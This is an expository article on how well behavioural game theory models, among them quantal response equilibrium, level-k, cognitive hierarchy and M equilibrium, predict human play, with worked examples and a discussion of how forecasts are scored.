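# How well behavioural game theory predicts human play

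## What is predicted and how predictions are scored

Behavioural game theory is the study of how people behave when the result of each person's choice depends on what others choose. Classical game theory works out what perfectly rational players would do in such situations. The behavioural branch keeps the mathematical description of the situation but replaces the perfect players with people who make mistakes, think only a few steps ahead, or care about more than their own money. Most predictions come from two families of model. Quantal response models assume that people choose with some noise, and cognitive hierarchy models assume that people differ in how many steps they reason. The accuracy of these models can be measured as a number, but that number depends a good deal on what researchers try to predict and how they score the predictions.

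### Games, best responses and equilibrium

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

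| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what a player believes others will do. A row player who believes the opponent will cooperate expects 5 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. If she believes the opponent will defect, she expects 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating, and if she thinks the two equally likely, she expects 3 and 1.5. Defecting is the best response to every belief, so theorists call cooperation a dominated action, meaning that another action gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

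A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing their own strategy alone. Here the only equilibrium is for both players to defect, even though both would earn more if both cooperated. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for an equilibrium by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at once.

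Some games have no such resting point in single actions. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins if the coins match, while the column player wins if they differ. Whatever the coins show, the loser would have won by showing the other side. The game does have a resting point in mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. Here, each player shows heads half the time and tails half the time. When the column player does this, heads and tails give the row player the same expected payoff, so the row player has no reason to change, and the same is true with the roles reversed. In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the *opponent* indifferent between the actions the opponent mixes.

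In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) defined an equilibrium as a combination of strategies that "counters" itself, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. He used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can randomise over their actions.

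### Why an equilibrium can fail as a forecast

The theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, and many games have several. In the game of chicken, each player can dare or back down. In the smallest whole-number version of Camerer's payoffs, two players who both dare lose 4 each, two who both back down get 1 each, and a lone darer gets 3 while the other gets nothing. This game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other backs down, and in the third, each player dares with probability one third. A forecaster who predicts "the Nash equilibrium" therefore has three forecasts and no rule for choosing one. Nash had already pointed out that each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-person game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but that this need not hold in other games. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*,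 makes the general point that rationality alone seldom yields definite predictions in strategic settings, and that theorists do not agree on what to add to it.

Another problem is that even a unique equilibrium can assign zero probability to actions people take. In the prisoner's dilemma, it assigns zero probability to cooperation, so a single cooperator refutes the prediction, at least if we take it literally. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) pooled ten published data sets with 142 two-player games and 13,863 individual choices. In 82% of the games, every equilibrium assigned zero probability to some action that at least one person took.

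To compare Nash equilibrium with other models, they had to modify it by assuming that each player chooses at random with some probability, which they estimated from data. They reported results for the best-fitting equilibrium of each game, the worst-fitting one and the average over all equilibria. They acknowledge that choosing the best-fitting equilibrium after seeing the data is cheating, but it sets an upper limit on how well this modified theory could predict play. A score reported for "Nash equilibrium" may therefore be for a modified version with an extra fitted parameter rather than for Nash's theory itself.

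An equilibrium can predict play badly even when it is unique and gives every action a substantial probability. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) ran games that people played only once, pairing a version in which behaviour fit the equilibrium well with one in which changed payoffs made it fit badly. In one of these games, symmetric matching pennies, people's choices split close to half and half. Goeree and Holt then raised one of the row player's payoffs. In theory the row player should still mix half and half, because those probabilities keep the column player indifferent and the column player's payoffs had not changed. But 96% of row players chose the action with the larger prize, according to *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*.

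Behavioural game theory grew out of experiments in which people did not play as standard theory predicted, and the first of these is as old as the equilibrium concept. In January 1950 the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran an early prisoner's dilemma at the Rand Corporation to show that Nash equilibrium would not necessarily predict behaviour. Holt and Roth report that players in that experiment and many later ones often managed to cooperate, at least to some degree. In the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but Camerer reports that people reject offers below 20% about half the time, and that proposers typically offer 40 to 50%. Camerer's method for the new field was to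 start with a game where standard theory makes a bold prediction, look for plausible explanations if behaviour differs, and then extend the formal theory to include them.

### Initial play and unseen games

Initial play means the choices people make in a game before they have any experience of it or feedback about it. It needs separate treatment because the case for equilibrium is much weaker there. Holt and Roth distinguish several readings of Nash equilibrium, including as advice that perfectly rational players could work out for themselves and as a point where behaviour may settle as people adjust to one another. The second reading gives a reason to expect equilibrium only after practice. In experiments, players often stray from equilibrium when they first meet a game, even one in which behaviour converges on it quickly. In other games, equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long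 people play.

According to Crawford, people's initial responses to a game seldom include dominated actions, though the prisoner's dilemma is a conspicuous exception. Their responses usually respect at most three or four rounds of iterated dominance, in which a player rules out the opponent's dominated actions, then any of their own that have become dominated as a result, and so on. Some equilibria require many more rounds.

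First attempts matter in practice because some games are played only once. Holt and Roth mention military, legal and political conflicts, where the players have no past play to consult and must rely on introspection. A forecast of initial play has to be based on the payoffs alone, while a forecast of experienced play can also use what the same people did in earlier rounds.

Nearly all behavioural models have parameters, numbers that a researcher chooses to best fit some data. A model with enough parameters can overfit, meaning that it closely fits the chance patterns in one experiment but does badly on the next. Wright and Leyton-Brown complained that work in the field had mostly explained existing data, which favours the most flexible model over the most accurate one. The remedy is out-of-sample prediction, which means forecasting data that the researcher did not use to set the parameters.

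Researchers often use cross-validation to test a model on data that were not used to fit it. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) explains the method for economists. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts, sets the parameters on nine of them and scores the predictions on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been the test set once. The average of the ten scores estimates how well the model would predict new data of the same kind. Liang adds that highly flexible machine-learning algorithms need cross-validation, while economic models with just a few parameters do not strictly need it. Comparing the two is fairer if both are cross-validated.

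The difficulty of the test depends on whether researchers divide the data by individual choice or by game. In an earlier version of their study, Wright and Leyton-Brown divided individual choices, so the model's parameters could reflect how some people had played a game before the model predicted how others played it. They later held out whole games, so that all the choices from a given game fell in either the training data or the test data. This is a harder test because the parameters must carry over from one set of payoffs to another. They also repeated the tenfold procedure ten times with new random divisions, to reduce the effect of chance. Someone who played several games may still appear in both the training and test data, so this is not a test on new people.

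### Scoring a forecast

People in the same position do different things, so a useful forecast states what share of them will take each action. Suppose 100 people play a game with three actions, and 60 choose A, 30 choose B and 10 choose C. The table shows the scores of four forecasts of their behaviour.

| Forecast for A / B / C | Choices guessed correctly | Log-likelihood | Completeness | Squared error |
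|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing (a third each) | 33% | −109.9 | 0% | 0.127 |
| A model: 50 / 30 / 20 | 60% | −93.8 | 80% | 0.020 |
| Best possible: 60 / 30 / 10 | 60% | −89.8 | 100% | 0 |
| A alone: 100 / 0 / 0 | 60% | minus infinity | undefined | 0.260 |

The share of choices guessed correctly is the easiest score to understand. The guess is the action with the highest forecast probability, and the score is how often people chose it. Every forecast that ranks A first gets 60%, whatever it implies about B and C, which is why Wright and Leyton-Brown rejected the measure. Crediting a forecast with the probability it gave to each choice people made is worse, because the forecast that matches the data exactly would score 46%, while the forecast of A alone would still score 60%. *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models* (d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for any data set, this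 second score is always highest for a forecast that puts all its probability on the most popular action.

Likelihood is the probability of all the observed choices together, according to the forecast. For the model in the table one multiplies 0.5 by itself 60 times, 0.3 by itself 30 times and 0.2 by itself 10 times, and then multiplies the three results. The product is absurdly small, so researchers work with its logarithm:

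60 × ln 0.5 + 30 × ln 0.3 + 10 × ln 0.2 = −41.6 − 36.1 − 16.1 = −93.8

Scores closer to zero are better. Uniform guessing gets −109.9. The model scores 16.1 higher, which means the observed choices are about nine million times as probable under the model as under uniform guessing. The highest possible score is −89.8, which a forecast gets by matching the observed shares exactly. The forecast of A alone has a likelihood of zero because 40 people chose B or C. Changing it to 98% for A and 1% each for B and C gives −185.4, which is still far worse than uniform guessing.

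Log-likelihood is probably the most common score in the field, but it depends on more than the quality of the forecast. If 200 people had split in the same proportions, the model's log-likelihood would be −187.6, though the forecast would be just as good. Now suppose a second group of 100 splits 90/5/5. A forecast of 60/30/10, which was perfect for the first group, is clearly wrong for this one, yet it scores −63.5, which is better than its score for the first group. The textbook argument for likelihood also assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and models with two or three parameters are approximations at best. d'Eon and colleagues therefore recommend squared error, the sum of the squared differences between forecast and observed shares. It is zero for a perfect forecast, does not grow with the number of players, and is finite even when a forecast contains zeros, so researchers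 can evaluate Nash equilibrium without modifying its predictions.

None of these numbers tells a reader how much better a forecast could have been. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, illustrate the difficulty with an accuracy of 55%, which would be a striking success for predicting whether a share price will rise and a miserable failure for predicting the movement of the Earth. Their answer is completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that a model attains:

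completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

*Machine Learning for Evaluating and Improving Theories*, by Fudenberg and Liang, uses the usual baseline for initial play, which is uniform guessing. When error is measured by negative log-likelihood, the model in the table reduces it by 16.1 of a possible 20.1 points, or 80%. The remaining 20% is predictable behaviour that the model fails to capture. A model close to 100% could gain little from better use of the payoffs, and further progress would need new information, for instance about the players.

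To estimate the lowest achievable error, Fudenberg and colleagues use a lookup table, which records how people in the training data played each game and predicts the same play in the test data. The table needs many observations of every game and has no entries for games outside the training data, so whole games cannot be held out for testing. A completeness figure based on such a table therefore measures how well a model predicts new choices in familiar games, which is an easier task than the one Wright and Leyton-Brown set.

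The completeness figure also depends on the games in the sample and the underlying score. The same model is 84% complete on squared error but 100% complete on correct guesses, because no single guess beats A. The standard measure also scores a theory at its best-fitting parameters, regardless of how many bad forecasts other parameter values would produce. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, a paper of November 2026, proposes a "probabilistic completeness" that counts the whole range of a theory's predictions, which lowers the score of a theory with many poorly fitting parameter values.

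## How the models work: noisy choice and limited reasoning

In a Nash equilibrium, players best respond to their beliefs about one another, and those beliefs are correct. The main behavioural models each keep one of these assumptions and relax the other. In quantal response equilibrium, people hold correct beliefs but respond to them with noise. In level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, people best respond to mistaken beliefs, because each person thinks the others do fewer steps of reasoning. Several later models relax both assumptions.

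### Noisy choice

The idea of noisy choice comes from psychology. When an experimenter asks which of two lights is brighter, people seldom err if the difference is large, but they come close to guessing if it is small. In a game, expected payoffs take the place of brightness, so costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. The usual formula is the logit rule, which gives the probability that a player chooses action a:

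P(a) = exp(λ × expected payoff of a) / sum of exp(λ × expected payoff of b) over all actions b

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and λ is the precision, which sets how sensitive choices are to payoff differences. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows towards infinity the rule approaches a best response. With two actions, the chance of taking the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−λ × payoff difference)). If λ = 1 and payoffs are in dollars, a player picks the better action 52% of the time when it pays ten cents more, 73% when it pays a dollar more and 95% when it pays three dollars more.

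The logit rule can also be derived from random errors. Suppose a player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and then takes the action with the highest total. If the errors are drawn independently from a bell-shaped curve called the extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit rule. The errors may be miscalculations, or they may represent real motives that the payoff table leaves out, such as envy or altruism.

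So far the rule describes one person who faces known expected payoffs. In a game, these payoffs depend on what the other players do, and their choices are noisy too. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) therefore defined a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a state in which every player responds with noise to the others' actual, noisy behaviour. In a QRE, calculating expected payoffs from the players' choice frequencies and putting them into the logit rule gives the same frequencies again. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such a state always exists.

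The following version of matching pennies gives Row a large prize at Up and Left. Row's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Up half the time, which makes Left and Right equally good for Column. Column plays Left 20% of the time, which makes Up and Down equally good for Row, since 4 × 0.2 = 1 × 0.8.

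To find the QRE, let q be the probability of Up and p the probability of Left. Up earns Row 4p on average and Down earns 1 − p, so Up is better by 5p − 1. Left earns Column 1 − q and Right earns q, so Left is better by 1 − 2q. With λ = 1 the logit rule gives

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(5p − 1)))

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 2q)))

Algebra will not isolate p and q, but repeated substitution works here. Starting from p = 0.5, the equation for q gives 0.82, and putting that into the equation for p gives 0.35. The next rounds give 0.68 and 0.41, then 0.74 and 0.38, and the numbers close in on q = 0.72 and p = 0.39. As a check, if Column plays Left 39% of the time, Up earns Row 1.56 and Down earns 0.61, and the logit rule turns that difference of 0.95 into 72% Up. Other values of λ give other equilibria:

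| λ | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 3 | 68% | 25% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Infinite (Nash equilibrium) | 50% | 20% |

Row plays Up half the time at both ends of the table and more than half the time everywhere in between. QRE therefore differs from Nash equilibrium with random mistakes mixed in, which would always have Row playing Up 50% of the time.

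Row's own prize matters in QRE because Row's choice probabilities depend directly on Row's expected payoffs. In the Nash equilibrium, they depend only on Column's payoffs. If a bigger prize leads Row to play Up more often, Column will play Left less often, which makes Up less attractive again. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that this reaction can dampen the effect of the prize but not cancel it. Suppose Row's prize rose and Row played Up no more often than before. Column would then have no reason to play Left less often. But with a bigger prize and at least as much Left, Up would be worth more to Row, so Row would play it more often, which contradicts the supposition. Goeree and Holt's matching pennies experiment had shown this "own-payoff effect".

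### Precision and the payoff scale

The value of λ depends on the unit of payoff. The logit rule multiplies each payoff by λ, so λ = 1 for payoffs in dollars is the same model as λ = 0.01 for payoffs in cents. Wright and Leyton-Brown had to convert every payoff in their ten data sets into expected cents to estimate one λ for all of them. Adding a constant to every payoff does not change the predicted choice probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between payoffs.

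A change of unit only requires rescaling λ, but a change in stakes alters the model's predictions if λ stays the same. If an experimenter pays ten times as much in the game above and people keep λ = 1, the model predicts the play shown for λ = 10, which is much closer to Nash equilibrium. People may not become that much more careful, however. Goeree and colleagues note that an error of 25 cents is unlikely in a decision about pennies and common in one about hundreds of dollars. They cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred and choices became no less variable. An older rule, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, makes the probability of an action proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ. Under this rule, multiplying all payoffs by ten has no effect, but adding a constant does, and the rule fails for negative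 payoffs. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (2018), a primer on QRE, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey warn that a λ that predicts well in one experiment may not do so in another with different people and payment rules.

A game can also have several QREs at the same λ, as in coordination games, where players want to match each other's choices. Researchers usually start from random play at λ = 0, trace the equilibrium continuously as λ rises, and report the QRE on that path. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in almost every game this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium as λ grows. This convention gives one prediction where Nash's theory may give three, but people may coordinate on a different outcome.

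### Limited steps of reasoning

Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and separately Rosemarie Nagel, introduced level-k models in the mid-1990s. A level-0 player does not think about the opponent and, in the simplest version, chooses every action with equal probability. A level-1 player believes that everyone else is level 0 and best responds to that belief, a level-2 player does the same believing that everyone else is level 1, and so on. Predicting a population's choices requires knowing the share of people at each level.

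Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, changed the beliefs. In a cognitive hierarchy, a level-k player best responds to a mixture of all lower levels, from 0 to k − 1. The player knows the relative sizes of these groups but does not realise that anyone else reasons as far or further. The shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, in which the share at level k is

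f(k) = exp(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and τ is the average level. The Poisson form follows from a guess about mental effort: if each further step strains working memory more, the number of people at level k relative to level k − 1 should fall as k rises, and here that ratio is τ/k. It leaves just one number to estimate. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5, which other researchers dispute.

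The standard illustration is a guessing game in which each member of a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone picks 0. Nobody should guess above 66.7, because two thirds of the average cannot be higher. If everyone sees this, nobody should guess above 44.4, and repeating the argument lowers the limit towards 0.

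Level-0 players guess at random, so their average is 50, and level-1 players guess two thirds of that, 33.3. A level-2 player in a level-k model thinks everyone else guesses 33.3 and therefore guesses 22.2. In a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many players at level 1 as at level 0, so a level-2 player believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7.

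| Level | Share of people (τ = 1.5) | Guess in level-k | Guess in cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Guesses in the level-k column keep falling towards zero, while those in the cognitive hierarchy column level off at about 22.3. That is two thirds of 33.5, the average guess of the whole population in the hierarchy, so its most sophisticated players would win. Their beliefs are nearly right because almost everyone is below them. A level-4 player in a level-k model thinks everyone else is at level 3, and this assumption that all others are exactly one level below becomes less accurate with every level. The cognitive hierarchy model's predicted average of 33.5 also lies within the range of 20 to 35 that Camerer and colleagues report for most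 groups.

The difference in beliefs matters more in a market-entry game, where people want to enter a market only if it has room for everyone who enters. Suppose there is room for 70% of the players. Level-1 players expect half of the others to enter at random, so they enter. In a level-k model, level-2 players expect everyone else to enter, so they stay out. Level-3 players expect an empty market, so they enter, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels. If there is room for only 30%, every level makes the opposite choice. Camerer and colleagues object that averaging over these levels gives a single jump in entry once there is room for half the players, whereas people's entry rates rise smoothly with the room available. In a cognitive hierarchy model, higher-level players enter when they expect lower levels to leave room, so total entry comes closer to the number of players the market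 can hold.

Hierarchy models also produce an own-payoff effect in the matching-pennies example. A level-1 Row player expects Left half the time and plays Up, which has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 0.5 for Down. With τ = 1.5, all higher levels of Row also play Up because they still expect Left more than 20% of the time. Level-1 Column players are indifferent and mix equally. Column players at level 2 and above play Right because they expect Row to play Up most of the time. Across all levels, Row plays Up 89% of the time and Column plays Left 28% of the time. Compared with the QRE with λ = 1, Row's choices are further from the Nash equilibrium and Column's are closer to it. Hierarchy models don't require a fixed-point calculation because each level depends only on those below.

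### Combining noise and levels

In a pure cognitive hierarchy, only level-0 players choose actions that are not best responses to their beliefs. A level-k model can include errors, but in the version Wright and Leyton-Brown tested, a player who errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong actions, however much it lowers their expected payoff. Three other models also limit reasoning, but they make an error less likely the more it lowers the player's expected payoff.

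Quantal level-k, which Stahl and Wilson proposed in 1994, has players at levels 0, 1 and 2. Level-0 players choose uniformly at random. Level-1 players respond to them by the logit rule with precision λ₁. Level-2 players respond with precision λ₂ to how they believe level-1 players choose. They may be wrong about level-1 players' precision, so the model has a separate parameter for the precision they believe level-1 players have. The three precisions and the shares of level-1 and level-2 players make five parameters. Stahl and Wilson interpret a low believed precision as a sign that level-2 players also take the random level-0 players into account.

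Quantal cognitive hierarchy is simpler. A player at level k responds by the logit rule to the mixture of all lower levels, and everyone above level 0 has the same λ. If level-0 players choose uniformly and the shares of the levels follow a Poisson distribution, the model has two parameters, λ and τ.

In noisy introspection (Goeree and Holt, 2004), all players reason in the same way rather than at different levels, and noise grows with each step of "what I think you think I will do". A player chooses with precision λ₀ and imagines the opponent choosing with the lower precision λ₀/t, where t is greater than 1. In the player's reasoning, the opponent in turn imagines the player choosing with precision λ₀/t², and so on. After enough steps, the precision is so low that the imagined choice is practically uniform, which gives the calculation a starting point. If t is very large, the imagined opponent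 is already close to random at the first step, so the prediction matches that for a noisy level-1 player. If t is barely above 1, the prediction in the matching-pennies example is almost the QRE.

The table gives each model's prediction for that example. The parameter values are merely illustrative, and fitted ones would differ.

| Model | Parameters | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | none | 50% | 20% |
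| QRE | λ = 1 | 72% | 39% |
| Cognitive hierarchy | τ = 1.5 | 89% | 28% |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | λ = 1, τ = 1.5 | 74% | 45% |
| Noisy introspection | λ₀ = 1, t = 2 | 80% | 41% |

All four behavioural models predict that Row plays Up well over half the time and that Column plays Left between 20% and 50% of the time. An experimenter who saw 75% Up and 40% Left could reject Nash equilibrium but could not easily tell which of the four models was right. Telling them apart requires data from many games, or evidence about what people believe and how they reason.

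### Can quantal response equilibrium be refuted?

By the mid-2000s, QRE had fitted data from auctions, bargaining and many other experiments, often very closely. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) asked how much that success meant. They proved that QRE can exactly match any choice frequencies in any single game, as long as people choose every action at least occasionally, because McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition leaves open how the errors are distributed.

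Their proof starts from the observed frequencies of each action. Beliefs are correct in a QRE, so these frequencies determine every player's expected payoffs, and each player faces an ordinary choice between actions with known values. The last step is to find errors, averaging zero for each action, that make each player choose actions at the observed frequencies.

Suppose people in the matching-pennies example played Up 10% of the time and Left 90% of the time. This would be perverse, because against 90% Left, Up is worth 3.6 to Row and Down only 0.1. But suppose Row judges Up without error and Down with an error of +4 with probability 90% and −36 with probability 10%, which averages zero. Down then appears to be worth 4.1 nine times in ten, and Row chooses it over Up. For Column, Left is worth 0.9 and Right 0.1. If Column judges Left without error and Right with an error of +1 with probability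 10% and −1/9 otherwise, which also averages zero, Column plays Left exactly 90% of the time. These frequencies are therefore a QRE, since both players are responding to each other's actual behaviour with errors that average zero.

In that construction the errors differ from action to action. Requiring every action to have the same error distribution does not solve the problem if the errors can be correlated. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey give an example with two actions worth 1 and 2. The errors work like a wheel with a circumference of 40, marked from −20 to 20. A random spin sets the better action's error, and the worse action's error is the number two steps further round. Both errors are uniform with an average of zero. But the worse action's error is higher by 2, which exceeds the difference of 1 in value, except on the 5% of spins where the two steps cross the join from 20 to −20. The player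 therefore picks the worse action 95% of the time.

Nobody in this dispute denies the theorem. Goeree and colleagues reply that it concerns a version of QRE that nobody uses, because virtually all applications assume errors that are independent and have the same distribution for every action. In 2005 they also restated the theory without any mention of errors. A regular QRE is one in which the rule that turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities satisfies four conditions:

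- Interiority: every action has a positive probability.
- Continuity: probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if the expected payoff of an action rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability than one with a lower expected payoff.

These conditions exclude the perverse frequencies and many others. Suppose Row played Up less than half the time. Left would then be the better action for Column, who would have to play it more than half the time. But Up is the better action for Row whenever Column plays Left more than 20% of the time, so Row would have to play Up more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. Checking the other cases in the same way shows that Row must play Up at least 50% of the time and Column must play Left between 20% and 50% of the time.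 This region contains 15% of all possible combinations. A logit QRE can reach any point inside this region if Row and Column can each have their own λ, but only points on the curve through the values in the λ table if they must share one.

A good fit is therefore stronger evidence in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma, according to the 2018 primer, QRE can explain any cooperation rate below one half. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three actions per player that McKelvey and Palfrey had analysed. Once λ passes a threshold, the logit model gives one action a probability near zero, and varying λ can produce almost any split of the rest between the other two, as long as the better one gets at least half. A close fit in this game is weak evidence for the logit model in particular.

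Monotonicity is also a stronger assumption than it looks, because some error distributions violate it. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and independent normal errors have a variance of 10 on the worst action and 0.01 on the other two, people would choose the worst action about a quarter of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues, who devised the example and put the worst action's share at about half, know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this. A later paper, *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, adds symmetry conditions across players and actions to the four axioms. This narrows the predictions but keeps the logit model as a special case.

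Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare several games while holding the error distribution fixed. With that distribution fixed, a player must choose an action more often if a payoff change raises its value and leaves the values of the player's other actions unchanged. Researchers lose much of this test when they estimate a new λ for every version of a game, which Haile and colleagues describe as the usual practice. Holding out whole games restores the test, because researchers must then estimate λ from other games.

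### The freedom to choose level-0

Hierarchy models have a similar loophole in what they assume about level-0 players. The usual assumption is that these players choose uniformly at random, which makes the models easy to refute. If only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so everyone above level 0 should pick 0. With τ = 1.5, the model predicts that at least 78% of players will do so. Camerer and colleagues report that zeros are more common with two players than with three but not nearly as common as the model predicts. Changing the level-0 assumption would not fix this error, because no guess does better than 0 whatever the opponent picks.

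In the game with a large group, a different assumption about level-0 players can explain a great deal. Someone who guesses 30 is a level-1 player if level-0 players average 45, and would be a level-3 player if they all picked about 101, which is just above the highest guess allowed. Any guess up to 66.7 is the best response to some level-0 average, so a researcher who picks the starting point after seeing the data can call almost anyone a level-1 player. Camerer and colleagues describe uniform choice as a "placeholder assumption" that later work could relax.

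d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) stress in *ElementaryNet* that the choice of level-0 behaviour matters at every level, because higher levels respond to level-0 players and to each other. Researchers have replaced uniform choice with simple rules such as picking the action with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case or the fairest outcome. GameNet, a neural network that predicts human play, instead learned its level-0 behaviour from data. d'Eon and colleagues proved that this part of the network can find the action with the largest payoff for the opponent and respond to it with noise. This is strategic reasoning, so the level-0 behaviour in such a network may really be level-1 thinking.

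Ruling this out requires a definition of "non-strategic", and d'Eon and colleagues take theirs from earlier work by Wright and Leyton-Brown. Roughly, behaviour is non-strategic if it cannot be written as a noisy best response to an opponent who favours a clearly dominant action whenever there is one. They guarantee this by combining the two players' payoffs in each cell into a single number, such as their sum or the player's own payoff, before any further calculation. Any rule built this way, or any average of such rules, either ignores the opponent's payoffs or sometimes plays actions that are dominated by a wide margin, whereas noisy best response does neither.

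The definition limits which rules researchers may call level-0, but many rules satisfy it, and it does not identify the one people follow. As with QRE's errors, the practical safeguard is for researchers to fix the rule in advance and apply it to games they did not use to choose it.

### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis (2018), in *M Equilibrium*, consider the beliefs in level-k models ad hoc. They also object that QRE requires players who are assumed to make mistakes to hold exactly correct beliefs, and all to hold the same ones. Nobody can solve the two equations for the matching-pennies example exactly, and even an approximate solution requires knowing λ. Nash equilibrium sometimes requires less of players, because when each has a dominant action, they will play the equilibrium whatever they believe about each other.

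Their alternative uses only rankings and has no parameters. It requires that:

- players choose actions more often the higher the expected payoff they believe those actions have; and
- players' beliefs, right or wrong, rank their actions in the same order as correct beliefs would.

An M equilibrium is the largest set of choices, together with the largest set of beliefs, that meets both conditions. The matching-pennies example has just one. In it, Row players choose Up at least 50% of the time and Column players choose Left between 20% and 50% of the time. Regular QRE allows the same range of choices but is stricter about beliefs. In a QRE with 39% Left, every Row player must believe that Left has a probability of exactly 39%. In the M equilibrium, one Row player may believe that Left has a probability of 25% and another 90%, because both beliefs make Up the better action. Column players may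 believe that Up has any probability from 50% to 100%.

M equilibrium can be refuted even though it predicts a whole region of choices, because the region shrinks quickly as games grow. Each M equilibrium allows only one ranking of each player's actions, so it covers at most a quarter of the possibilities when two players have two actions each, and at most one thirty-sixth when they have three. A game can, however, have several M equilibria.

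Goeree and Louis tested the idea with five versions of an asymmetric matching-pennies game. They chose the payoffs so that Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each predicted the same behaviour in all five. People's choices and reported beliefs nevertheless differed substantially between versions. The beliefs also varied from person to person and did not match actual play in any version. These results count against any model that assumes correct and shared beliefs. They are weaker support for M equilibrium, because a theory that permits a wide range of choices and beliefs is more likely to fit whatever people do.

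*S Equilibrium* (2023) makes a related criticism, that M equilibrium's sets of choices "can be unrealistically large even in simple games". One reason is that M equilibrium includes every regular QRE, even the completely random play of a logit model with λ = 0. A set is also hard to score as a forecast, because it does not specify which of its points is most likely. Goeree and Louis offer a companion model, μ-equilibrium, that predicts a single point by attaching a fixed probability to each rank. If the better of two actions always gets 70%, the prediction for the example is 70% Up and 30% Left. But researchers have to estimate the 70% from data, so μ-equilibrium lacks one of the attractions of M equilibrium, which has no parameters.

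## Laboratory tests on single games

Researchers first argued for these models with experiments on single games. The most telling experiments change a payoff that does not affect the equilibrium. If behaviour changes anyway, the cause must be something the equilibrium leaves out.

### One payoff changed

Goeree and Holt built most of their ten pairs of games on this plan. They call the version in which equilibrium predicts play well a "treasure" and its partner a "contradiction". The players were economics students at the University of Virginia, who came in groups of ten and earned an average of about $35 in two hours. Everyone began with ten rounds of a different game and then played about six games once each, with unrelated games between the two versions of a pair.

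In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number of cents from 180 to 300. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty R to the one who claimed less. With R = 5, claims of 210 and 250 earn 215 and 205. A player who knew the other's claim would want to claim one cent less, unless it was 180, so nobody should claim 300. But if nobody claims 300, nobody should claim 299 either, and the same reasoning rules out every other claim above 180. For any R above 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to claim 180.

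Fifty people played with a penalty of R = 180 and with R = 5. The equilibrium is the same in both cases. At the high penalty, close to 80% claimed 180, the bottom of the range, and the average claim was 201. At the low penalty, about the same share claimed 300, the top of the range, and the average was 280.

Level-1 reasoning predicts this without any fitting. The best choice against random claims is 180 when R = 180 and 290 or 291 when R = 5. With R = 5, claiming 300 instead costs less than half a cent on average, so even a little noise will spread choices over the top of the range. Goeree and Holt ran the two versions to test the direction of the effect, which they expected because claiming too much loses little money when R is small, but they did not forecast the average claims.

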